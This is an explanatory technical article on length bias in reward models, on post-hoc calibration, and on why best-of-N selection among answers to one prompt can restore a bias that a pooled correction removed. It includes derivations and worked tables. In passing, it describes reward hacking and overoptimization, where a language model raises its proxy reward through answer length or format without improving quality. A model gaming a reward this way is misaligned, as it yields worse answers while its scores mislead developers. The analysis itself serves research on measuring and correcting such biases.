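# How best-of-N selection can bring back reward-model biases that debiasing had removed

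## Reward models, their biases and best-of-N selection

A reward model is trained on preference comparisons to give each answer to a prompt a numerical score. Developers use the scores to train language models and to choose among their answers, but the scores often depend on surface traits such as length as well as on quality. In 2025, Huang and colleagues published a correction for length known as post-hoc calibration. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five reward models and found that it cut the average correlation between score and length across all answers to all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correction increased the dependence on length in three of the four modern reward models for open-ended prompts and in all four for maths problems.

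In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so scores are compared only between answers to the same prompt.

### From comparisons to scores

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers collect comparisons instead. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model acting as judge, sees a prompt x with two answers and marks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. Training fits these numbers to the annotators' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

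P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over the dataset.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities, so the comparisons give no reason to prefer either set of scores. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and more data of the same kind would not determine it, because every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. A score of 4 for an answer about tax law and a score of 2 for an answer about pasta are therefore no evidence that the first answer is better.

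Preference data can also fail to separate a trait that annotators care about from one that merely accompanies it, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. For example, if the winning answers in a dataset tend to be both more accurate and longer, a reward model that scores only accuracy may fit the choices about as well as one that also gives some credit for length.

### Where length bias comes from

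Length bias is a tendency to score answers higher or lower for their length when their quality is the same. It usually comes from the training data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that preferred answers were longer on average in all four preference datasets they examined. In LMSYS-Arena, where visitors to a public website vote between two chatbots, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. The gap was wider in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions with GPT-4 as the judge (325 words against 239), and narrower in UltraFeedback, also judged by GPT-4 (198 against 175). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bias is milder in UltraFeedback because GPT-4 had to rate helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately before any overall preference was determined.

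Human annotators favor longer answers only slightly. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate by Findeis and colleagues (2025), who had a language model label pairs of answers on the principle that longer is better. Its labels matched 57.1% of the human votes in Chatbot Arena, compared with about 50% expected from random labels. However, training can turn this slight preference into a strong one, and language models trained against reward models with this bias tend to write longer answers as training goes on. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes that annotators may prefer longer answers because they unconsciously assume those answers are more comprehensive.

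*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores of 4,000 answers from a reward model trained on a well-known dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and the scores rise with length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), ten commonly used reward models scored three versions of GPT-4's answers: a detailed one, the original and a concise one. For all ten models, the detailed versions had the highest average score and the concise versions the lowest.

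Neither result isolates length, because a detailed answer usually contains more information as well as more words. People often want the detail, and some prompts ask for it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes its own length correction, leaves open whether the true correlation between length and human preference is zero. A positive correlation between score and length therefore reflects both bias and deserved credit, and a correction that reduces it to zero may remove some of both. To measure the bias alone, an experimenter has to hold quality fixed and vary the length.

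### Newer models that penalise long answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran such an experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Maths suits the purpose because a solution can be made several times longer and still be correct. For each problem, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, attempt a solution 100 times, checked the results, and drew one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct and incorrect solutions were close in length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times longer with the same final answer. The rewritten solutions averaged 477 words.

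Each reward model had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one, first when the correct solution was concise and then when it was verbose. A reward model without length bias would succeed equally often in both cases.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect (%) | Verbose correct beats incorrect (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
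| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |

The old DeBERTa model shows the classic bias towards long answers. It does no better than chance when solutions are equal in length, so its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions reflects their length and hardly any ability to judge the maths. The four newer models are biased towards concise solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores the correct solution higher about four times in five when it is concise, but little more than half the time when it is long. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which their developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. If that is right, the curation overcorrected for the original bias.

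The test covers only one subject, and a rewrite that adds explanation and context changes a solution's style as well as its length. The newer models' low scores for long answers also do not extend to every dataset. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mixes safety, reasoning and chat, Fein and colleagues found a positive rank correlation between score and length for all five models, from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. The two findings are compatible because longer answers in a mixed benchmark may be better on the whole, and a model can give higher scores to their content while giving lower scores to padding in a maths solution. A length effect measured on one dataset may therefore differ in size, or even in sign, on another.

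### Best-of-N selection, step by step

Best-of-N selection starts with a prompt and a number N. The reference policy, which is the language model that writes the answers, samples N answers independently, with enough randomness that they differ. The reward model scores each answer, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score and discards the rest.

The table below gives an invented example with N = 4, for the prompt "Why does ice float?". It assumes a reward model that adds 0.01 points for every word, whatever the word contributes. Real scores do not come divided into parts like this.

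| Answer | Words | Score | Part due to length | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 90 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| C | 180 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 120 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Selection keeps C, which scores 2.6 points. B has the highest remainder, but C is 90 words longer than B, and the 0.9 points this adds more than make up the difference. Adding 10 to all four scores or doubling them would not change the choice, because selection depends only on the order of the scores within the set. The constant that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves undetermined therefore does not affect the choice here.

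A larger N gives the reward model's ranking errors more opportunity to affect the selection, because a set of 64 answers is more likely than a smaller set to include one that owes its score to something the reward model overrates. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true reward, meaning the answer quality one wants, from the proxy reward that the reward model supplies. Always choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward can lead to a lower true reward, a failure known as overoptimization. Surface traits are a likely cause because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its quality.

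Developers use best-of-N selection at inference, when a model is answering users, to get better answers through extra computation without further training. They also use it to filter training data. The developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, fine-tuned it on answers chosen by best-of-N, and Zhang and colleagues built training pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers to each prompt. In both cases, training passes on whatever the selection favours to the next model.

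Researchers also use best-of-N as a cheap stand-in for reinforcement learning, which changes the weights of the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, the training objective subtracts a penalty, β times the divergence from the reference policy. The ideal outcome of such training has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

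Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference policy gives answer y to prompt x, and a small β lets the scores dominate. Best-of-N also favors high-scoring answers and requires only sampling and scoring, but Lamparth and colleagues call it a coarse proxy for the ideal policy. A softer rule, which picks one of the N answers at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β), converges on the ideal policy as N grows. Always taking the top answer, as best-of-N does, is the limit of this rule as β approaches zero.

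### How far selection moves the answers

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-N it is the average, over the answers that selection produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become than it was under the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-N there is a simple bound:

KL(best-of-N ‖ reference) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

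The expression can be derived from the answers' ranks. Give each answer a number u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. For a random answer, u is uniformly distributed. The highest of N such numbers has density N·u^(N−1), so the divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1)·log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 0 for N = 1, about 0.64 nats for N = 4 and about 3.2 nats for N = 64.

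This formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound under more general conditions. The bound can be loose. If a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the N, which is generally true of long free-text answers.

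Beirami and colleagues also show that, with the reward model as judge, the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the reference policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for N = 64. So a modest divergence is enough to bring the output almost to the top of the reward model's ranking. The bound limits how far the answers move overall but sets no separate limit on any one trait, such as length.

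### The audit distribution and the selected distribution

The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and answers used to measure a bias and check whether it has been removed. The selected distribution is the set of answers that come out after selection or training based on the reward. The two can differ because selection changes which answers come out.

In their AlpacaEval experiment, Lamparth and colleagues held out 512 prompts and had a small language model write 64 answers to each. The audit distribution was all 32,768 answers, pooled across prompts, and post-hoc calibration brought the correlation on it down to 0.037. The selected distribution for a given reward model contained the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, 512 in total.

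A reward model's measured length dependence depends partly on the answers used to measure it. Lamparth and colleagues define reliance as a set of coefficients that describe how far the scores follow length and other traits across a stated distribution. The coefficients therefore change with the distribution, even when the reward model stays the same. A correction fitted on the audit distribution can set the length coefficient to exactly zero there, but the coefficient will generally be nonzero on the distribution of selected answers.

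## How a length correction is fitted and why it passes its own check

Post-hoc calibration leaves the reward model itself unchanged. It needs only a batch of answers, their lengths and the scores that the reward model has already given them. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + b(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, b(ℓ) is a bonus or penalty that depends on length alone, and r\* is the score that would remain without it. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so the method estimates b from the batch and subtracts it.

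### Fitting the curve

The simplest way to estimate length bias is to compare the average scores of answers of different lengths. Suppose that answers of about 2,000 characters score 0.8 points more on average than answers of about 1,000 characters. The method treats the 0.8 points as length bias and deducts them from the longer answer's score whenever it compares two answers of these lengths.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as "about" 2,000 characters. A narrow range contains few answers, which makes the average noisy, while a wide range mixes lengths that may carry different bonuses. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression, which fits a short straight line around each length and gives the nearest answers the most weight. The procedure has six steps:

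1. Collect the score and the length of every answer in the batch.
2. For an answer of length ℓ, find the answers closest to it in length. The bandwidth f sets how many to use: with f = 1/3, it is the nearest third of the batch.
3. Weight each of these neighbours by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance from ℓ and D is the distance of the farthest neighbour. A neighbour halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way has a weight of 0.02.
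4. Fit a straight line of score against length through the weighted neighbours. Its height at ℓ is the expected score for that length, ŝ(ℓ).
5. Reduce the weight of answers that score far above or below the curve, so that a few unusual answers do not bend it, and fit again. Huang and colleagues use three rounds of this.
6. Subtract γ·ŝ(ℓ) from the score of the answer.

The strength constant γ controls how much of the curve is removed. At γ = 0 the scores don't change, and at γ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, the whole curve is removed. Fitting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on a single processor.

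Huang and colleagues did not tune the bandwidth for individual reward models. They used 1/3 for their two large collections of answers and 0.9 for a benchmark with only 5,970 answers, where some lengths are rare. The choice made little difference on that benchmark, where the average gain in accuracy stayed between 2.68 and 2.96 points for bandwidths from 0.1 to 1.0.

### What the method assumes

The fitted curve estimates the average score at each length. Under the two-part formula, that average is

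E[r | ℓ] = E[r\* | ℓ] + b(ℓ)

The method's main assumption is that the average true quality, E[r\* | ℓ], is the same at every length. If so, the curve equals the bias plus a constant, which cancels when two scores are compared. Huang and colleagues state the assumption for pairs, where the expected difference in true quality is zero given only the lengths of the two answers.

Where longer answers are better on average, the subtraction removes deserved credit too, because scores and lengths alone cannot separate the two terms.

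The remaining assumptions are easier to meet. The batch must contain enough answers at each length, and the bonus b must be similar for answers of similar length.

Huang and colleagues consider the main assumption reasonable for a general set of prompts but acknowledge that it can fail for a particular set. If every prompt asked for the most concise answer possible, for example, quality would clearly depend on length. They offer γ as a control for users who know something about how quality relates to length in their own data, but it helps only if those users have evidence from outside the scores.

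### The gains on RewardBench

The first test used RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher. Its result is its average accuracy over four subsets (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Huang and colleagues corrected the scores of 33 reward models, fitting a separate curve for each model on all 5,970 answers.

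The correction raised the result by 2.93 points on average. The 3.11 points reported in the paper's abstract come from a variant that deducts a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character before fitting the curve. With the plain version, five of the 33 models lost accuracy, none by much more than one point. The method therefore appeared to be an improvement with almost no downside, and it required no new data or training.

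However, RewardBench itself favours short answers. Huang and colleagues report that always choosing the shorter answer would be right 60% of the time overall and 90% on the hard chat subset. Any correction that lowers the scores of long answers is therefore likely to gain accuracy, whether or not it improves the model's judgement of quality. Reward models with a stronger preference for length also tended to gain more on hard chat (a correlation of 0.76).

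The results for different values of γ suggest the same thing. Average accuracy was highest at γ = 1.4, which more than cancels the curve and leaves a preference for short answers. Huang and colleagues accept that the ideal correlation between score and length on RewardBench is slightly negative, so the main assumption is not quite true of the benchmark they use for their largest set of results. Part of the 2.93 points probably comes from the benchmark's preference for short answers, but the published results do not show how much.

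Huang and colleagues also measured the bias itself, as the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench. Its average size across the reward models was 0.293 before the correction and 0.023 after it. The fixed penalty alone reduced it only to 0.209, because the same deduction per character is too large for some models and too small for others. They conclude that a weak correlation prevents reward hacking, meaning that a language model trained on the corrected scores can no longer raise its reward through length alone. But they measured the correlation on the same answers they had used to fit the curve.

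### Why the targeted reliance is zero by construction

Lamparth and colleagues describe a simpler correction that makes the problem with this check easy to see. It replaces the curve with a straight line. Let d be the length of an answer minus the average length over the audit distribution, and let E stand for an average over that distribution. For a single trait, the linear reliance of the score on length is

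g = E[d·r] / E[d²]

This is the slope of the ordinary least-squares line, or the number of points by which the score rises per unit of length. The correction subtracts the line, so the new score is r′ = r − g·d. The reliance of the new score has the numerator

E[d·r′] = E[d·r] − g·E[d²]

E[d·r′] = E[d·r] − E[d·r] = 0

The second line follows from substituting the definition of g into the first. The corrected score's reliance on length is therefore exactly zero on the audit distribution. Because d averages zero, E[d·r′] is also the covariance of the corrected score and length, so their pooled correlation is zero too.

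The proof uses no fact about the reward model, the answers or their quality, so it would also hold if r were a list of random numbers.

With several traits, the coefficients come from regressing the score on all of them together. Subtracting the length term sets the length coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged, again only on the audit distribution. The score may still correlate with length, positively or negatively, because other traits that correlate with length still affect the score.

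If the correction subtracts γ·g·d, where γ is the strength constant, the remaining reliance is (1 − γ)·g. This is zero at γ = 1 and has the opposite sign from g at γ = 1.4. Lamparth and colleagues kept γ at 1 when they later tested post-hoc calibration under best-of-N selection, because that value is designed to remove the pooled reliance.

Lamparth and colleagues note that a non-linear correction may not bring the linear coefficient exactly to zero. But locally weighted regression follows the typical score at each length, so subtracting the fitted curve leaves little trend with length. A correlation of 0.023 is about what one would expect if such a procedure worked as designed.

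### An example with five answers

The five invented answers below have an average length of 300 words, and d is measured in hundreds of words from that average.

| Answer | Words | d | Score r | Length part g·d | Corrected score r′ | d·r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −2 | 1.3 | −1.0 | 2.3 | −4.6 |
| B | 200 | −1 | 2.6 | −0.5 | 3.1 | −3.1 |
| C | 300 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| D | 400 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
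| E | 500 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The products d·r add up to 5.0 and the squares of d add up to 10, so g is 0.5 points per hundred words. The correlation between score and length is 0.87 before the correction. After the correction, the last column adds up to zero, so the correlation is zero too. If we replaced the five scores with five die rolls and recalculated g, the last column would still add up to zero.

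The correction moves E from first place to third and puts B first. The new order is right if the reward model had added half a point per hundred words regardless of quality. But if the longer answers were better by that amount, the correction has removed points they deserved and promoted a worse answer. The correlation between length and corrected score is zero in both cases, so checking it doesn't distinguish them.

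The corrected scores also show no overall trend with length across the five answers, but they do among the three highest-scoring ones, B, D and E. The original scores of these three favored longer answers, rising by 0.3 points per hundred words. The correction deducted 0.5 points per hundred words, so their corrected scores fall by 0.2 and favor shorter answers. The calculation also doesn't account for which prompt each answer belongs to.

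### What a check on the same data can detect

A near-zero correlation on the fitted answers mostly confirms that the subtraction was done. It is still worth reporting when the correction is a curve, because a curve can fit badly. If the bandwidth is too wide, for example, the curve could miss a bend in the relationship between score and length and leave a visible trend. The correlation of 0.023 makes such a failure unlikely on RewardBench.

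Measuring the correlation on new prompts is a somewhat harder test. Lamparth and colleagues got their figure of 0.037 this way, using AlpacaEval prompts that they had kept out of the fit. This rules out a curve that only fit noise in one sample. However, the new answers came from the same language model and the same kind of prompt, and the correlation was again calculated over all prompts pooled.

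Ranking accuracy is a separate check. Fitting the curve doesn't use the labels for the better and worse answers, so the correction could have lowered accuracy. Accuracy did fall badly in one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, which applied the simpler averaging method to language models used as reward models. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, for example, dropped from 71.5 to 49.9. The small losses among the 33 standard reward models are therefore evidence that post-hoc calibration did not destroy their ability to rank RewardBench answers.

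Neither measure can establish that the subtracted part was bias, or that the correction holds on the selected distribution.

### Tests beyond the fitted correlation

Huang and colleagues went further than this check. In one experiment, they used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 language models by their answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. Calibration generally brought the rankings closer to human votes in Chatbot Arena and to a GPT-4 ranking adjusted for length. The best of the calibrated models reached a rank correlation of 0.975 with one version of the human ranking.

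Huang and colleagues also varied length on purpose. Five language models answered the prompts once normally, once with an instruction to give as much detail as possible, and once with an instruction to be concise. An evaluator that is sensitive to length will give the same language model very different win rates across the three versions. The normalised variance of these win rates was between 9.0% and 11.8% for the eight calibrated reward models, and between 12.1% and 37.8% with the fixed penalty. This is better evidence than a low correlation, because the instruction changes the length while the language model and the prompts stay the same. However, a detailed answer may still contain more information.

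In the experiment closest to best-of-N selection, a language model had written five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues used the reward model's scores to pick the best and worst of the five, then trained the language model to prefer the best to the worst, using direct preference optimization (DPO). They compared the original scores with the calibrated ones for two language models and two reward models. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which is how often GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline answer after a statistical adjustment for length, and the average length of the trained model's answers.

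| Language model and reward model | Win rate, original scores (%) | Win rate, calibrated scores (%) | Characters, original scores | Characters, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8 | 51.4 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0 | 50.5 | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8 | 69.5 | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2 | 70.5 | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The win rate rose by about 7 to 10 points in all four cases, and the answers became 15% to 24% shorter. Training with the original scores had lowered the average result on eight standard benchmarks, and calibration recovered part of that loss. These substantial gains come from answers that the language models wrote after training on the calibrated scores, so they are good evidence that those scores were more useful for training than the original ones.

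They are weaker evidence that the length bias had gone. A win rate measures the overall result, so a reward model that had moved from a strong preference for long answers to a mild preference for short ones could produce the same improvement. We would expect shorter answers in either case. Choosing the best of five answers is also fairly mild selection, because the bound on divergence from the reference policy is about 0.8 nats, compared with 3.2 nats for the best of 64.

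Lamparth and colleagues also note that Huang and colleagues report only the average of the eight benchmarks, which could hide a loss on one of them, and did not measure whether the trained models had changed in other traits, such as confidence or flattery.

Fein and colleagues argue more generally that length corrections of this type usually remove a bias as measured by a statistic pooled over all prompts. The bias may still affect selection among answers to a single prompt. Huang and colleagues chose among five answers to the same prompt in their training experiment, but they did not report how the calibrated scores varied with length within each set.

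## Why choosing among answers to one prompt brings the bias back

Post-hoc calibration fits its curve to answers pooled across all prompts, but best-of-N selection compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The pooled correlation between score and length can therefore be zero while scores still depend on length within every set of candidates. This mismatch is the best-supported explanation for why the bias returns. The bias may also return because selection picks the highest scores, whereas the correction adjusts only average scores, or because the candidates come from a different language model, or answer a different kind of prompt, than the audit answers.

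### Shifts that leave the choice unchanged

Suppose that a reward model's score contains a part c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) = s(x, y) + c(x)

Such a constant does not affect best-of-N selection, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that it does not affect reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty either. In the formula for the ideal outcome of that training, c(x) multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by exp(c(x)/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

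Preference comparisons don't determine c(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, so two reward models trained on the same data can have different c(x) and still choose the same answer for every prompt. But a length correction fitted on answers pooled across prompts can differ between the two models, because c(x) shifts each prompt's average score and so changes the apparent relationship between score and length.

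### Pooling answers to different prompts

The invented example below has two answers to each of two prompts, "What is a leap year?" and "How does a bill become law?" The four answers average 300 words, and d is each answer's difference from that average, in hundreds of words.

| Prompt | Words | d | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap year | 100 | −2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Leap year | 300 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
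| Bill | 300 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Bill | 500 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

For each prompt, the longer answer has 200 more words and scores 0.2 points more, so the within-prompt slope is 0.1 points per hundred words. The answers about the bill average 200 words longer and 0.8 points higher than the answers about leap years, so the between-prompt slope is 0.4. The least-squares line through all four answers has a slope of 0.25, and subtracting that line from the scores gives the last column.

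The corrected scores have no pooled correlation with length, because the products of d and corrected score add up to zero. Within each prompt, however, the correction has replaced a mild bias toward the longer answer with a stronger bias toward the shorter one. The original scores put the longer answer ahead by 0.2 points, while the corrected scores put the shorter one ahead by 0.3, which changes the within-prompt slope from 0.1 to −0.15.

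The law of total covariance explains the result. For the length ℓ and the score r,

Cov(ℓ, r) = E[Cov(ℓ, r | x)] + Cov(E[ℓ | x], E[r | x])

The first term is the covariance of length and score among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is the covariance between the prompts' average lengths and their average scores. In the example they are 0.1 and 0.4, so the pooled covariance is 0.5. The variance of length splits the same way, with 1 within prompts and 1 between them, for a total of 2. The pooled slope is the covariance divided by the variance, 0.5/2 = 0.25.

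If w is the share of the length variance that lies within prompts, the general rule is

pooled slope = w · (within-prompt slope) + (1 − w) · (between-prompt slope)

Lamparth and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for several traits at once. After the correction has subtracted the pooled slope, the slope that remains within prompts is

(1 − w) · (within-prompt slope − between-prompt slope)

With w = 0.5, this is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.15, as in the table. The remaining slope is zero only if the two slopes were equal before the correction, or if all the variation in length lies within prompts. Otherwise, the corrected reward favors short answers if the between-prompt slope was larger than the within-prompt slope, and long answers if it was smaller. The same correction to the same reward model can therefore leave slopes of opposite sign on two sets of prompts.

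An imperfect correction may still reduce the bias. If a reward model prefers long answers, subtracting the pooled slope weakens the within-prompt preference as long as the pooled slope is positive and less than twice the within-prompt slope. In the example, the pooled slope is two and a half times the within-prompt slope, so the correction replaces the preference for long answers with a stronger preference for short ones. If the within-prompt slope had been 0.3, the pooled slope would have been 0.35, and the correction would have changed the within-prompt slope from 0.3 to −0.05.

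Which of these happens can depend on the prompt constant c(x). Adding 1 point to both scores for the bill prompt changes neither choice, but it raises the pooled slope to 0.5, and the correction then leaves a within-prompt slope of −0.4. Subtracting 0.6 points from both scores would instead bring the pooled slope to 0.1, and the correction would remove the within-prompt preference completely. So whether the correction works depends on a constant that the training data do not determine and that does not affect which answer is selected.

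On real prompts, the between-prompt slope may well differ from the within-prompt slope. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of difficulty, which can affect the average length of a prompt's answers. If a reward model also tends to give higher scores to all answers to hard questions, or to all answers to easy ones, pooling will mix this tendency with the model's preference for length.

### Fitting the slope within prompts

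One remedy is to compare each answer only with the other answers to its prompt when fitting the slope. Lamparth and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts the prompt's average score from each score and the prompt's average length from each length, then fits the line to these differences. They prove that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the slope. In the example above, the slope is 0.1, and subtracting the length effect it implies from the original scores gives the two answers to each prompt equal scores.

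This version needs at least two answers to each prompt, and it too brings the measured bias to zero by construction on the answers used for the fit. It removes only the average within-prompt slope. Suppose half the prompts have a slope of 0.3, perhaps because they ask for detailed explanations, and the other half have a slope of −0.1. The average is 0.1, and subtracting it leaves slopes of 0.2 and −0.2. Selection will then favour long answers to half the prompts and short answers to the rest, but an average over prompts would show no length bias because the two cancel.

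In deriving post-hoc calibration, Huang and colleagues state their main assumption for pairs of answers to the same prompt, but they estimate the bias from the average score of all answers of each length, regardless of prompt. This estimate requires the stronger assumption that prompts with long answers do not have higher or lower scores in general.

Huang and colleagues did fit differences in one experiment, where GPT-4 compared two answers to the same prompt instead of scoring each separately. They converted its preference into a score difference and fitted the curve relating that to the difference in length. Any constant the prompt adds to both scores cancels in the difference, so this variant avoids the pooling problem. However, they used it to rank language models and did not test it under best-of-N selection.

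The strongest evidence that the pooled version can still help within prompts is the higher win rates in their training experiment, which chose among five answers to the same prompt. Given the decomposition, the likely reason is that both reward models in the experiment were among the eight that Huang and colleagues had singled out for severe length bias. Subtracting the pooled slope reduces the bias within a prompt only if that slope is less than twice the within-prompt slope, which is more likely when the reward model strongly prefers long answers to the same prompt.

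### Evidence that pooling matters

The most direct evidence about length comes from a best-of-64 test by Lamparth and colleagues, in which post-hoc calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation with length but not the dependence on length within prompts. They measured both on the same answers. When the pooled covariance is near zero and the within-prompt covariance is not, the between-prompt covariance must be nearly equal to the within-prompt covariance in size and opposite in sign. The results don't match the formula exactly, because they averaged per-prompt correlations, which gives every prompt equal weight, while the formula averages covariances, which gives more weight to prompts with widely varying answers.

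Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the same kind of mismatch in a different quantity, the agreement between scores and answer quality. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers each. GPT-5, as the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores, which the study treated as the answers' true quality.

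The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg used the judge to choose the best of the four answers to each prompt, the choices captured 21.0% of the possible gain, where 0% is choosing at random and 100% is always choosing the answer with the highest reference score. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

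Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference. Some prompts had better answers than others on the whole, and the judge and the reference largely agreed on which. By the law of total covariance, differences within prompts contribute 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts, which don't affect the choice among four answers to one prompt.

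Landesberg repeated the comparison with five judges on 500 prompts. The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, from 0.31 versus 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.87 versus 0.70 for GPT-5.2. On 512 maths problems, where only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between prompts, the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. The decomposition predicts this, since there is less between-prompt variation to inflate the overall correlation.

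In a test that comes close to a length correction, Landesberg recalibrated the five judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely. Recalibrating on the score alone raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on selection, because it cannot reverse the order of two answers. Adding length as a second input raised the overall correlation by 38%, but the share of pairs within prompts that were in the right order fell by 3.7 percentage points. The share of the possible gain that selection captured still rose by 2.6 points. Landesberg attributes this rise to using length to break ties, which is better than leaving them to chance even if length is a poor guide.

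The study is still only indirect evidence about debiasing, because it did not test a method for removing length bias and Landesberg found no systematic effect of length on the judge's errors. Ties also caused part of the poor selection. GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs were tied, and the choice among tied answers was random. Reward models should rarely have this problem because they output finely graded numbers.

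The four answers also came from different sources, including a larger language model and one with different instructions, whereas best-of-N selection usually draws all its candidates from one model. Landesberg ran a pilot with candidates from a single model. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and selection captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. These figures are very uncertain because the pilot used only 24 prompts.

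### Equal averages with unequal spread

Even a perfect fit within prompts would adjust only the average score at each length. The spread of scores around that average would stay the same, and the highest of many scores depends heavily on that spread.

Suppose that a language model writes 64 answers to one prompt, 32 short and 32 long. After the correction, both groups have normally distributed scores with an average of zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for the short answers and 2 for the long ones. Score and length are then uncorrelated, even within the prompt. To find out how often a short answer wins, let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) the chance that a standard normal number falls below t. Then

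P(short answer wins) = ∫ 32 φ(t) Φ(t)³¹ Φ(t/2)³² dt ≈ 0.021

The factor 32 φ(t) Φ(t)³¹ is the density of the highest short answer's score, and Φ(t/2)³² is the chance that all 32 long answers score below t. Numerical integration gives 0.021, so a long answer wins about 98% of the time.

The effect depends on the number of candidates, N. The table repeats the calculation for other values of N, always with half the answers short and half long.

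| N | Long answer wins (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 62 |
| 16 | 86 |
| 64 | 98 |
| 256 | 99.9 |

With one answer of each kind there is no length preference, so a test on pairs would not reveal the problem. The within-prompt correlation would not reveal it either, so an experimenter would have to check the length of the selected answers.

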